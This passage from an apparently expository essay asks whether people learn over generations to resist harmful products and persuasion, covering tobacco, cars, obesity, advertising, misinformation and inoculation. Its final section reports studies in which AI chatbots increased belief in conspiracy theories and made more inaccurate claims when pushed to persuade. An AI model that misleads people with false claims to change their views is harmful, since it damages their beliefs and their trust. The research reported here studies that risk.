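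British customs had turned against smoking before Parliament acted, as Graham would expect. In Australia, 69% of parents supported the age limit for social media before it took effect, while 86% of the children were using the platforms. Customs had changed among voters but hardly at all among the children the law restricts. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Why Bans Fail*, makes a similar point in the title of his essay about it, *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*.

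Many teenagers think social media is bad for people their age, and many of the students in the trap experiment would have paid to be rid of it, so it would be too simple to conclude that teenagers failed to learn. They lacked a way to leave together, which individual knowledge cannot provide. A law can in principle provide one, so the age limit is better understood as an attempt to act on what people have learned than as a substitute for learning. Parents seem to see it this way too. The communication researcher Drew Cingel told UC Davis that parents try to guide their children but know the technologies are better funded and more powerful than they are, and want outside help.

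This reading assumes that the lesson is correct. If Odgers is right, legislators may be repeating the mistake of earlier panics over new media, and some children will lose friends and information for little benefit. Critics of age limits in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) mostly accept that social media can do harm, but argue that blocking it infringes children's rights to information and free expression. Neither side of the dispute gives much reason to wait for young people to adapt. There was little to adapt to if the harm is small, and if it is large, twenty years of experience have produced a generation that distrusts the platforms but still uses them for hours a day.

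Australia may eventually provide better evidence. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children for over two years, during which many will turn 16 and be free to open accounts. If they then use social media less than 16-year-olds did in 2025, the age limit will have left them with a habit or belief of their own. The limit will have only delayed their use if they catch up within a few months.

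## Are these four cases a fair sample?

Researchers study tobacco, opioids, gambling machines and social media because each caused, or seems to have caused, serious and lasting harm. If a product hurt people for a year or two and then disappeared, there would be no surveys of its use by birth cohort. Defenders of generational learning can therefore object that these four cases make societies look worse at learning than they are, much as a survey of hospital patients would exaggerate how ill most people are.

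### Dangers that ended quickly

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and its manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November. It had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. The harm lag was only about four years, compared with at least 35 for cigarettes.

The millennium bug did even less damage. Many computers stored years as two digits, so people feared they would fail on 1 January 2000. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, says that most would only have shown the wrong date, and that engineers had fixed the vast majority of systems in time.

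The objection is therefore right that societies deal with some dangers quickly. But these two successes don't support generational learning, because both dangers ended before a new generation could learn anything. Pregnant women were safer in 1965 than in 1960 mainly because pharmacies had stopped selling the drug. Defending generational learning requires forgotten cases in which people could still get a harmful product and those born later chose to avoid it. There may be many such cases, but nobody seems to have counted them.

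Dangers that nobody noticed are missing from the sample too. American drivers began buying leaded petrol in 1923, and the United States didn't ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. The lead lowered children's intelligence by amounts that no parent could have detected, and researchers found the damage only by measuring lead in blood and teeth. If other products do similar harm that nobody has measured, the four cases could make societies look better at learning than they are.

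### Alarms that faded

In another version of the objection, social media is one of many technologies that frightened parents but turned out to be fine. The psychologist Amy Orben, who took part in the dispute over social media's harm, describes the earlier alarms in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Critics in the eighteenth century thought that novels caused reading addiction and immoral behaviour. The number of radios in the United States grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. Legislators restricted them, but teenagers remained aggressive, and suspicion turned to television.

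Orben argues that these alarms follow a cycle. The public starts to worry about a new technology, and politicians gain attention by sharing the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they make much progress, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to that.

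On this account, the alarm over radio ended because people moved on, not because researchers showed that radio was safe or because children learned to listen in moderation. Orben cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, people depend on it too much for anyone to control it easily. She doesn't conclude that governments should wait for better evidence.

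### Why unfamiliar technologies seem dangerous

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, tested one explanation for the cycle. They first asked 202 Americans what was causing a decline in the young, and used the answers, along with historical complaints, to make a list of 24 technologies and social changes. In December 2019, 1,500 people chosen to resemble the adult population ticked the items they had experienced while growing up and the items they thought were contributing to the decline of today's youth. Half the participants, chosen at random, answered the question about decline first.

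About 73% of participants blamed social media, 31% television, 5% radio and 2% novels. In general, more people blamed newer inventions. Participants were 56% more likely to blame something they hadn't grown up with. Because the main analysis compared each person's answers about different items, a general dislike of the young can't explain the result.

The effect of unfamiliarity is smaller than it appears from the 56% figure. People who hadn't grown up with an item were about nine percentage points more likely to blame it, but the gap shrank to about four points once the model accounted for which item they were judging. Part of the nine-point gap therefore arose because new things, such as smartphones, are both less familiar to older people and more widely blamed. The survey also told participants that children appeared to be in decline, which encouraged them to look for something to blame.

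Protzko and Schooler do not say whether any of the technologies is harmful. Their result is a good reason to discount some of the alarm of a 60-year-old who has never used TikTok. By the same reasoning, we should discount the calm of people who grew up with a product, as most adults in 1950 had with cigarettes.

### Did people adapt, or was there little harm?

Worry about a technology can fade because it never did much harm, because people learned to use it safely, or because they stopped noticing harm that continues. Only the second counts as adaptation here, and showing that it happened requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on how worried people were. If novels were dangerous until society adapted, readers in 1780 should have suffered more than equally keen readers in 1880. No one has shown that they did, so there is no basis for crediting adaptation with the safety of novels.

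Writers often skip this step. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, for example, says that fears about new technologies such as portable cameras faded "as societies adapted to them". People's expectations did change. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt had a policeman stop a 15-year-old from photographing him as he left church, according to Magid, whereas politicians now expect cameras everywhere. But this may only mean that people got used to less privacy.

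People can also warn about the wrong danger. Magid wrote a guide to children's online safety in 1994 and admits that it focused on risks that proved rare and missed others that mattered more, including cyberbullying and obsessive use. The guide exaggerated the dangers it covered, but the internet was still not safe for children.

### Why driving became safer

Cars are a much better example for defenders of adaptation, because the harm was real and people counted it from early on. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives the figures.

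| | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 4,079 | 324 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 49 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 13 |

Deaths per vehicle fell by 96%, but total deaths rose almost tenfold because Americans had over 200 times as many vehicles. Deaths per person didn't peak until 1937, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Total deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972.

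The geographer John Adams gives the strongest version of the case for learning. In *Two methods of transport-safety myth building*, he calls the fall in deaths per vehicle "a social learning process" that has little to do with technology or law. He relies on a pattern that Reuben Smeed described in 1949:

deaths per vehicle = 0.0003 × (people per vehicle)^(2/3)

As a country acquires more vehicles, deaths per vehicle fall. Adams points out that countries with few cars today have death rates per vehicle at least as high as those of the Model T era, even though they import modern cars. *Smeed's Law, Seat Belts and the Emperor's New Clothes* also gives safer vehicles no credit for this decline, on the theory that people take more risks when they feel safer.

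Smeed's formula works quite well for the United States in 1960. With about 2.4 people per vehicle, it predicts 54 deaths per 100,000 vehicles, and the actual figure was 49. By 2024 there were about 1.1 people per vehicle, and the formula predicts 33, but the actual figure was 13. Something other than the spread of cars must have prevented more than half of the deaths predicted for 2024.

Most of that extra improvement probably came from engineering, law and medicine. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the American road safety regulator, combined evaluations of individual devices. In his example, 1,000 unbelted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths to 879, and adding three-point seat belts would have reduced them to 510. He did this for every important device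 and estimated that, between 1960 and 2012, vehicle technology cut the risk of death by 56% and everything else together cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19), which gives the actual 81% fall in deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks.

Drivers' behaviour affects both halves, since a seat belt works only if someone wears it. Some cars had offered belts since 1956, and their benefits were well known by 1984. But the only abrupt improvement in vehicle safety in Kahane's figures came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. Evidently, many drivers had been told about belts and still not worn them.

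"Everything else" includes experience, but also better roads, faster ambulances and a smaller share of young drivers. In *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, Kopits and Cropper (2008) tried to separate such causes in 32 countries. They estimated that the falling share of young people could explain nearly 30% of the decline in deaths per kilometre among vehicle occupants from 1970 to 2000. Reduced alcohol abuse accounted for a decline of less than 6% in most countries, and better access to doctors also helped.

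Their model leaves a fall of about 4% a year unexplained, which compounds to roughly 70% over 30 years. Learning could account for some of this, but safer cars could too, because the model measures vehicle safety only indirectly.

Engineering and federal rules can't explain as much before 1960, so Adams's argument is stronger for that period. Drivers and pedestrians surely learned to deal with traffic, but deaths per vehicle can also fall without anyone becoming more careful. When few people own cars, each car meets many pedestrians, and as those pedestrians buy cars, there are fewer people on foot to hit.

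Figures on road deaths by birth cohort are inconclusive. *Comparison of Secular Trends in Road Injury Mortality* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) estimates that Americans born in 2010–14 had a 76% lower risk of dying on the roads than those born in 1955–59, but its data end in 2014, when the younger group were still small children. *Mortality from motorcycle crashes* (Puac-Polanco, Keyes and Li, 2016) reports that baby boomers had an unusually high risk of death among American motorcyclists. After more than a century of cars, 15- to 24-year-olds still have one of the highest road death rates of any American age group, which suggests that parents don't pass on their driving experience well to their children.

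Roads therefore pass the decline test, and societies did learn. But much of what they learned went into windscreens, crash barriers and traffic law, which protect even people who never learned it themselves. This knowledge is also hard for a generation to forget, because new drivers don't need to know how an airbag works to be protected by it.

### Why later generations became heavier

Obesity, by contrast, became common at younger ages in later generations. *Getting Heavier, Younger* (Lee et al., 2010) compared Americans by year of birth. At least 20% of those born between 1966 and 1985 had obesity by their twenties. People born between 1946 and 1965 reached that level in their thirties, and those born between 1926 and 1935 only in their fifties. The younger cohorts had grown up with far more dietary advice, and food companies had printed standard nutrition labels since 1994.

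Processed food is probably one of several causes. In a 2019 trial led by Kevin Hall, 20 adults lived in a research hospital and spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on minimally processed food, eating as much as they liked. The meals served on the two diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fibre. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained almost a kilogram. A four-week trial can't show what caused a rise over fifty years, and desk jobs and cheaper food may also have contributed. But it suggests that people can overeat without ignoring any advice about fat or sugar.

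Some of the advice also helped companies sell more food. When experts told people to eat less fat, manufacturers sold low-fat biscuits with plenty of sugar, much as tobacco companies had sold light cigarettes to worried smokers.

A defender of adaptation could reply that weight is the wrong measure. Kahane calculates that an American's risk of dying from heart disease between the ages of 60 and 70 fell by about 65% from 1960 to 2010, even as Americans got heavier. He credits medicines, surgery, diet and changes in lifestyle. This is a fair point about total harm, although medicines and surgery protect people without requiring them to eat differently.

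Obesity may now be falling in the United States. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults with obesity fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while the share who took drugs such as Ozempic to lose weight rose to about 12%. If the drugs caused the fall, this is another case in which doctors and chemists reduced a harm after warnings had failed to.

### What seems to decide the outcome

Learning seems to work best when harm is quick and visible, its cause is clear, people can easily stop using the product, addiction is weak, and no seller is working against the lesson. The table rates the four main cases on these features. The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable.

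| | Quick, visible harm | Clear cause | Easy exit | Weak addiction | No seller opposing the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | No | Only after research | No | No | No |
| Opioids | Overdoses yes, addiction less so | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Gambling machines | Quick but easy to hide | Yes | For most players | Not for heavy players | No |
| Social media | No | Disputed | Not while friends stay | Varies | No |

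The last column is the same for all four products, so we can't tell from these cases alone how much sellers matter. Cars are a useful contrast because manufacturers can sell safer cars at a profit, even though they resisted some safety rules. A tobacco company that made its cigarettes non-addictive would lose many of its customers.

Crack was highly addictive and had determined sellers, yet many teenagers who saw what it did to users refused to try it. This suggests that people deciding whether to start need to see the harm and know its cause, while weak addiction and an easy exit mainly help people who have already started. If so, the first two columns should matter most for generational learning. The fall in teenage vaping after 2020 fits this idea, although laws changed at the same time.

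This is a plausible hypothesis, but it is too early to call it a rule. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and adding cars and obesity to the four main cases still gives only six examples, so many other rules would fit them equally well. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to call a harm "visible" because people learned to avoid it.

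Even a random sample of four would give us little information about how often societies learn in time. If they succeeded with 53% of harmful products, four products picked at random would still all be failures about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). These four were not picked at random, so we can't use them to estimate how common failure is. They show that failure can last for decades in rich countries with good researchers and a free press.

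## Do people become harder to persuade with experience?

In all four main cases, companies tried to influence what people believed about the product, so avoiding harm partly meant resisting persuasion. Lessons about persuasion could also apply more widely than lessons about any one drug. Someone who knows how salespeople create false urgency can use that knowledge against a car dealer, a casino or a fraudster. If people get better at resisting persuasion with experience and pass on what they learn, each generation should be harder to persuade than the one before.

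### Persuasion knowledge

The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994) set out the standard version of this idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In their model, people draw on their knowledge of the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself.

Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when someone starts to recognize a remark as a persuasion tactic. Suppose a car salesman mentions that another customer is coming back for the same car this afternoon. A first-time buyer thinks the car may soon be gone and hurries. A buyer who recognizes the tactic learns something about the salesman instead, and may then doubt what he says about the engine too.

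People learn about persuasion tactics from their own encounters and from friends, parents and journalists. Friestad and Wright therefore expect a culture's shared knowledge of tactics to build up, so a tactic that worked on one generation may fail on the next. The data scientist Chen Xing points out in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* that this means some research findings about persuasion will go out of date.

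There is better evidence that individuals learn about persuasion than that cultures do. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, although even young children know some of the tactics. This age effect doesn't show that later generations know more. If every child starts with little knowledge and learns along the way, 30-year-olds today may know no more than 30-year-olds did in 1965. Friestad and Wright (1995), in *Persuasion Knowledge*, found that ordinary people and researchers share many basic beliefs about how television advertising works. This suggests a common stock of knowledge, but a single survey can't show that it has grown.

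Recognizing a tactic doesn't always make people resist it. Across four studies, *Beyond Skepticism* found that thinking about persuasion tactics can make a seller seem more credible.

People may also fail to use what they know when the format changes. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant that hadn't disclosed its hygiene grade. Participants judged the restaurant more harshly, and remembered the omission more often, if they heard about it in a recorded phone conversation than if they saw a Yelp page. They evidently could work out why a restaurant might hide its grade, but the web page didn't prompt them to. Gurney and colleagues also describe research showing that films withheld from critics before release earn significantly more than reviewed films of similar quality, so audiences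 aren't suspicious enough, despite long experience of bad films.

### Has advertising become weaker?

If consumers have learned to resist advertising, it should sell less than it used to. Researchers measure its effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in a brand's sales when its advertising rises by 1%. *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) combined studies published between 1960 and 2008 and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.12, compared with 0.22 in a 1984 review. At these averages, a company that advertised 10% more could expect 1.2% more sales instead of 2.2%. The paper also found that the elasticity had declined over time.

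Learning is only one possible reason for the decline. More advertisements now compete for the same attention. Sethuraman and his co-authors also found that advertising works better for new products than for mature ones, so a market full of established brands would show weaker effects even if consumers hadn't changed. The decline isn't certain, either. An earlier version of the analysis, *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), described the average as "relatively stable".

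A more recent analysis suggests that researchers' methods improved while consumers stayed much the same. Small studies sometimes find large effects by chance, and researchers are most likely to report those results. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, applied several methods to the same 538 estimates. A simple average of the short-term estimates, the method used in older reviews, gave 0.09. Giving more weight to precise studies and correcting for selective reporting reduced the short-term figure to 0.0008 and the long-term figure from 0.14 to 0.03.

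Korkames and colleagues found no decline in the original studies' estimates. If anything, the elasticity rose by 0.00004 a year, or a trivial 0.002 over fifty years. Internet advertising, the newest medium they examined, had the highest elasticity. We would expect the opposite if decades of television commercials had made people resistant to advertising in general.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) also found that television advertising has much smaller effects than earlier research had reported, and that more than 80% of brands lost money on the last dollar they spent on it. If advertising was always this weak, consumers didn't need to learn to resist it. But these studies measure how much a brand's advertising raises its own sales, not whether decades of cigarette advertising made smoking seem normal, which may have mattered more to public health.

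### The first web banners

Early web advertising provides the most dramatic decline. In October 1994 the website HotWired ran one of the first banner ads, for the phone company AT&T. According to Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, the founder of the agency that made it recalled that 44% of viewers clicked on it at first. (The investor Andrew Chen, in *The Law of Shitty Clickthroughs*, puts the figure at 78%, so neither is very reliable.) By 1997 the average click rate for banners was about 5%, and by early 2000 it was about 0.5%, according to ClickZ's *Are Click-Through Rates Really Declining?*

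Web users did learn something. Xavier Drèze and François-Xavier Hussherr tracked people's eye movements and found that they avoided looking at banners. But the same people changed within a few years, much like Doctorow's FarmVille players, so generational turnover didn't cause the change.

Much of the decline may have had causes other than resistance. The first web users were enthusiasts who clicked on things out of curiosity, and a broader public then joined them. The number of banners also grew. If someone clicks on one banner a week while the number she sees each week rises from 20 to 200, her click rate falls from 5% to 0.5% even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

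People who never click on an advertisement may still be influenced by it. A study described in INFORMS's *O.R. STUDY FAULTS RELIANCE ON CLICK-THROUGH RATES TO ASSESS BANNER ADS* (2002) found that the more often consumers saw banners, the more likely they were to buy, even if they didn't click.

Advertisers meanwhile found formats that people hadn't learned to ignore. *The Decade in Online Advertising* (Bruner, 2005) reports that by the first half of 2004, 40% of American spending on online advertising went to search engines. A habit of ignoring banners at the top of the page doesn't protect people from search advertisements, which relate to something they have just asked for.

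### Are people hard to fool in the first place?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a different reason for optimism, arguing that people were never very gullible. If believing others had routinely harmed listeners, he reasons, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would have collapsed. Evolution therefore equipped people to judge what they hear, an ability that Dan Sperber, Mercier and colleagues had earlier named "epistemic vigilance". People check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the arguments for it are good, and whether the speaker is competent and cares about the listener's interests. When they are too tired or distracted to check, Mercier says, they tend to reject new claims rather than accept them.

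Mercier has good evidence that mass persuasion often fails. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign calls, visits and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts increased hostility to Jews where antisemitism was already strong, but backfired where it had historically been weak. Mercier adds that many people who profess absurd beliefs don't act on them. For example, many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but hardly any tried to rescue a child.

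If Mercier is right that people evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them, generational learning is less necessary but also less likely. People in 1920 had the same evolved vigilance as people today, and they still took up cigarettes.

Mercier's critics can also point out that a persuader can satisfy all of these checks and still be wrong. Doctors who wrongly came to believe that opioids were rarely addictive were vigilant in just the way he describes, because they had heard it from specialists they had good reason to trust.

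Average effects can be misleading too, because some persuaders need very few successes. If a fraudster sends a million messages and one recipient in 20,000 loses $2,000, the fraudster makes $100,000 even though 99.995% of recipients resisted.

Another weakness is that repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the right answer, as Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*. Mercier could fairly reply that the study used trivia statements, and that people check more carefully when something is at stake.

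The most relevant evidence on experience comes from studies of lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, reviewed experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that they could distinguish lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These experiments somewhat understate people's ability, since outside the laboratory they can check a story or ask someone who knows the speaker. Professional experience didn't help much. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer found that police officers, judges and other professionals scored about 56%, compared with 54% for students and other members of the public.

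The likely reason is poor feedback. A detective who wrongly believes a suspect may never find out, so twenty years of interviews can make her more confident without making her more accurate. Knowing the subject may not help either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people with expertise in the topic were no better at resisting AI persuasion, though people who enjoyed thinking hard resisted it better.

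### False news and fraud by age

People who grew up with the internet seem to be worse than older people at spotting false news online, though they should be better at it if generational learning protects them. Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true. Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They were also more inclined to call a headline false, but the researchers measured this general suspicion separately from the ability to tell the difference.

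A 2023 YouGov survey of Americans found a large gap on a test of 20 headlines developed by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues.

| | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 correct | 11% | 36% |
| 10 or fewer correct | 36% | 9% |

Someone who guessed on every headline would get about 10 right. Older people follow the news more closely, so they may have recognized more of the true headlines. They also don't always apply their skill. *Less Than You Think* (Guess et al., 2019) found that during the 2016 election campaign, Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from false news sites as the youngest adults.

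The fraud figures are similarly mixed. Among Americans who reported a fraud to the Federal Trade Commission in 2023, 44% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 25% of those in their seventies. But the typical loss was $480 for victims in their twenties, $803 for those in their seventies and $1,450 for those over 80. Older people have more savings to lose, and some have become less mentally sharp. They may also be more likely to report an attempt that failed, which would make them look more resistant than they are.

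We can't tell whether young people are more gullible than their grandparents were at the same age, because nobody gave 20-year-olds these tests in 1970. Older people's better scores could come from experience, which would mean that individuals do become harder to fool. But if the skill takes forty years of adult life to acquire, it doesn't protect the young, and growing up surrounded by false news has not helped them acquire it sooner.

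### Growing up with propaganda

Early exposure to persuasion can entrench beliefs instead of making people resistant to them. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed German surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked about attitudes to Jews. Germans who had grown up under the Nazi regime were considerably more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. More than fifty years after the regime fell, the share of this group with extreme views on several questions was two to three times the share in the whole population.

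Antisemitism peaked among Germans who grew up under the Nazis, which is unusually good evidence of a cohort effect. If people simply became more prejudiced with age, Germans born earlier should have been even more antisemitic, but they were less so. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which might have affected their views. But the increase was greatest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which suggests that Nazi teaching had most effect where it agreed with what adults already said at home.

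That last finding matches Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who are already inclined to believe it. But it doesn't explain why children who went to school before or after Nazi rule grew up less antisemitic than children in the same districts who went to school during it.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, comes closer to an experiment because China introduced new politics textbooks in different provinces in different years. The researchers surveyed almost 2,000 students at Peking University and found that those who had studied the new books viewed China's government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the authorities had intended.

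Friestad and Wright's model helps explain why pupils didn't resist. In the model, a message changes meaning only when people recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, and a ten-year-old who hears something from a teacher takes it for a lesson. This is a serious problem for generational learning, which relies on what people learn when young, because the openness that lets parents pass on true warnings also lets governments pass on false ones.

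### Inoculation

Some psychologists have tried to teach resistance directly instead of waiting for experience to build it. In the early 1960s William McGuire proposed that people could build defences against an argument if they first met a weakened version of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. He tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who had never heard such a belief attacked were easy to sway, but those who had first read a few objections with replies resisted better.

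John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, found that inoculated people resisted persuasion more than untreated people did, by 0.43 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of resistance to about the 67th.

Newer versions teach people to recognize general techniques, such as emotional language or false choices, because nobody can prepare a reply to every false claim in advance. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, ran short videos of this kind as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, viewers were about five percentage points more likely than other users to identify the technique in a test question. This is a small effect, although a video can reach millions of people cheaply. The test also didn't measure whether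 viewers who recognized manipulation were less affected by it.

The protection fades quickly. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues studied a game in which players practise spreading false news. The benefit lasted at least three months among players whom the researchers tested regularly, apparently because the tests acted as reminders. Among the other players, it had mostly disappeared after two months.

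Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed this up with five experiments on 11,759 people in *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation*. Texts and videos that taught people to resist misinformation could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the effect as it faded, and the researchers concluded that people lose their resistance largely because they forget.

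This loss happens within individuals, unlike generational forgetting, and can take only weeks. A lesson at school is therefore unlikely to protect anyone for life unless someone keeps repeating it.

### The cost of distrust

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) argued in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that games meant to inoculate players against misinformation largely teach general suspicion. When they reanalysed earlier experiments, players had become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling which ones were. Such suspicion protects people from false stories but also leads them to dismiss true warnings. Supporters of inoculation have found a partial remedy. Johannes Leder and colleagues reported in 2024 that players did become more discerning if they also practised on examples and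 learned which answers were right.

Fact-checks and media literacy lessons can have the same problem as games. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested both in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong for *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024). The interventions made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones.

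When training makes people doubt true stories as well as false ones, the harm can easily outweigh the benefit, because most news is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, of which 5 are false, and believes 40% of the false ones and 70% of the true ones. Training halves her belief in the false stories, which spares her one false belief. If it also lowers her belief in the true stories from 70% to 65%, she loses almost five true beliefs. Mercier, Alberto Acerbi and Sacha Altay (2022) make a similar calculation in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* and conclude that increasing trust in reliable sources would often do more good. Counting beliefs doesn't settle whether training helps, though, because a false belief about a medicine can do more damage than several true stories about local politics do good.

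People who have learned to distrust persuasion may also reject true warnings that would have protected them from harmful products. After a lifetime of advertising, a smoker in the 1950s might have assumed that everyone was selling something and dismissed Doll and Hill's findings linking smoking to lung cancer.

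## How persuasive is AI, and do people learn to resist it?

Unlike an advertisement, an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer almost any objection within seconds. Chatbots like this run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation.

AI's ability to persuade can help people. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Costello and colleagues later reported in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) that chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. People who learned to ignore chatbots altogether would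 avoid some harm but miss some useful corrections.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

One early worry was that a chatbot could use personal information to choose the argument most likely to persuade each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. Without them, it did about as well as the humans, according to Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are*.

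A much larger experiment suggests that personal information matters less. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. Personalizing the arguments added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points.

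Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one this model ranked highest. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

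The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It shifted their views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the extra claims were false. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at first by 26.1 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no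 more convincing. More likely, a chatbot pushed to produce more supporting claims also produces more false ones.

Chatbots can also change opinions about famous politicians, though these are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an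 AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them more careful, but it didn't make them immune.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

People have dealt with human persuaders all their lives, so comparing AI with skilled humans shows how much harder AI might be to resist. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues.

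| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down.

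AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

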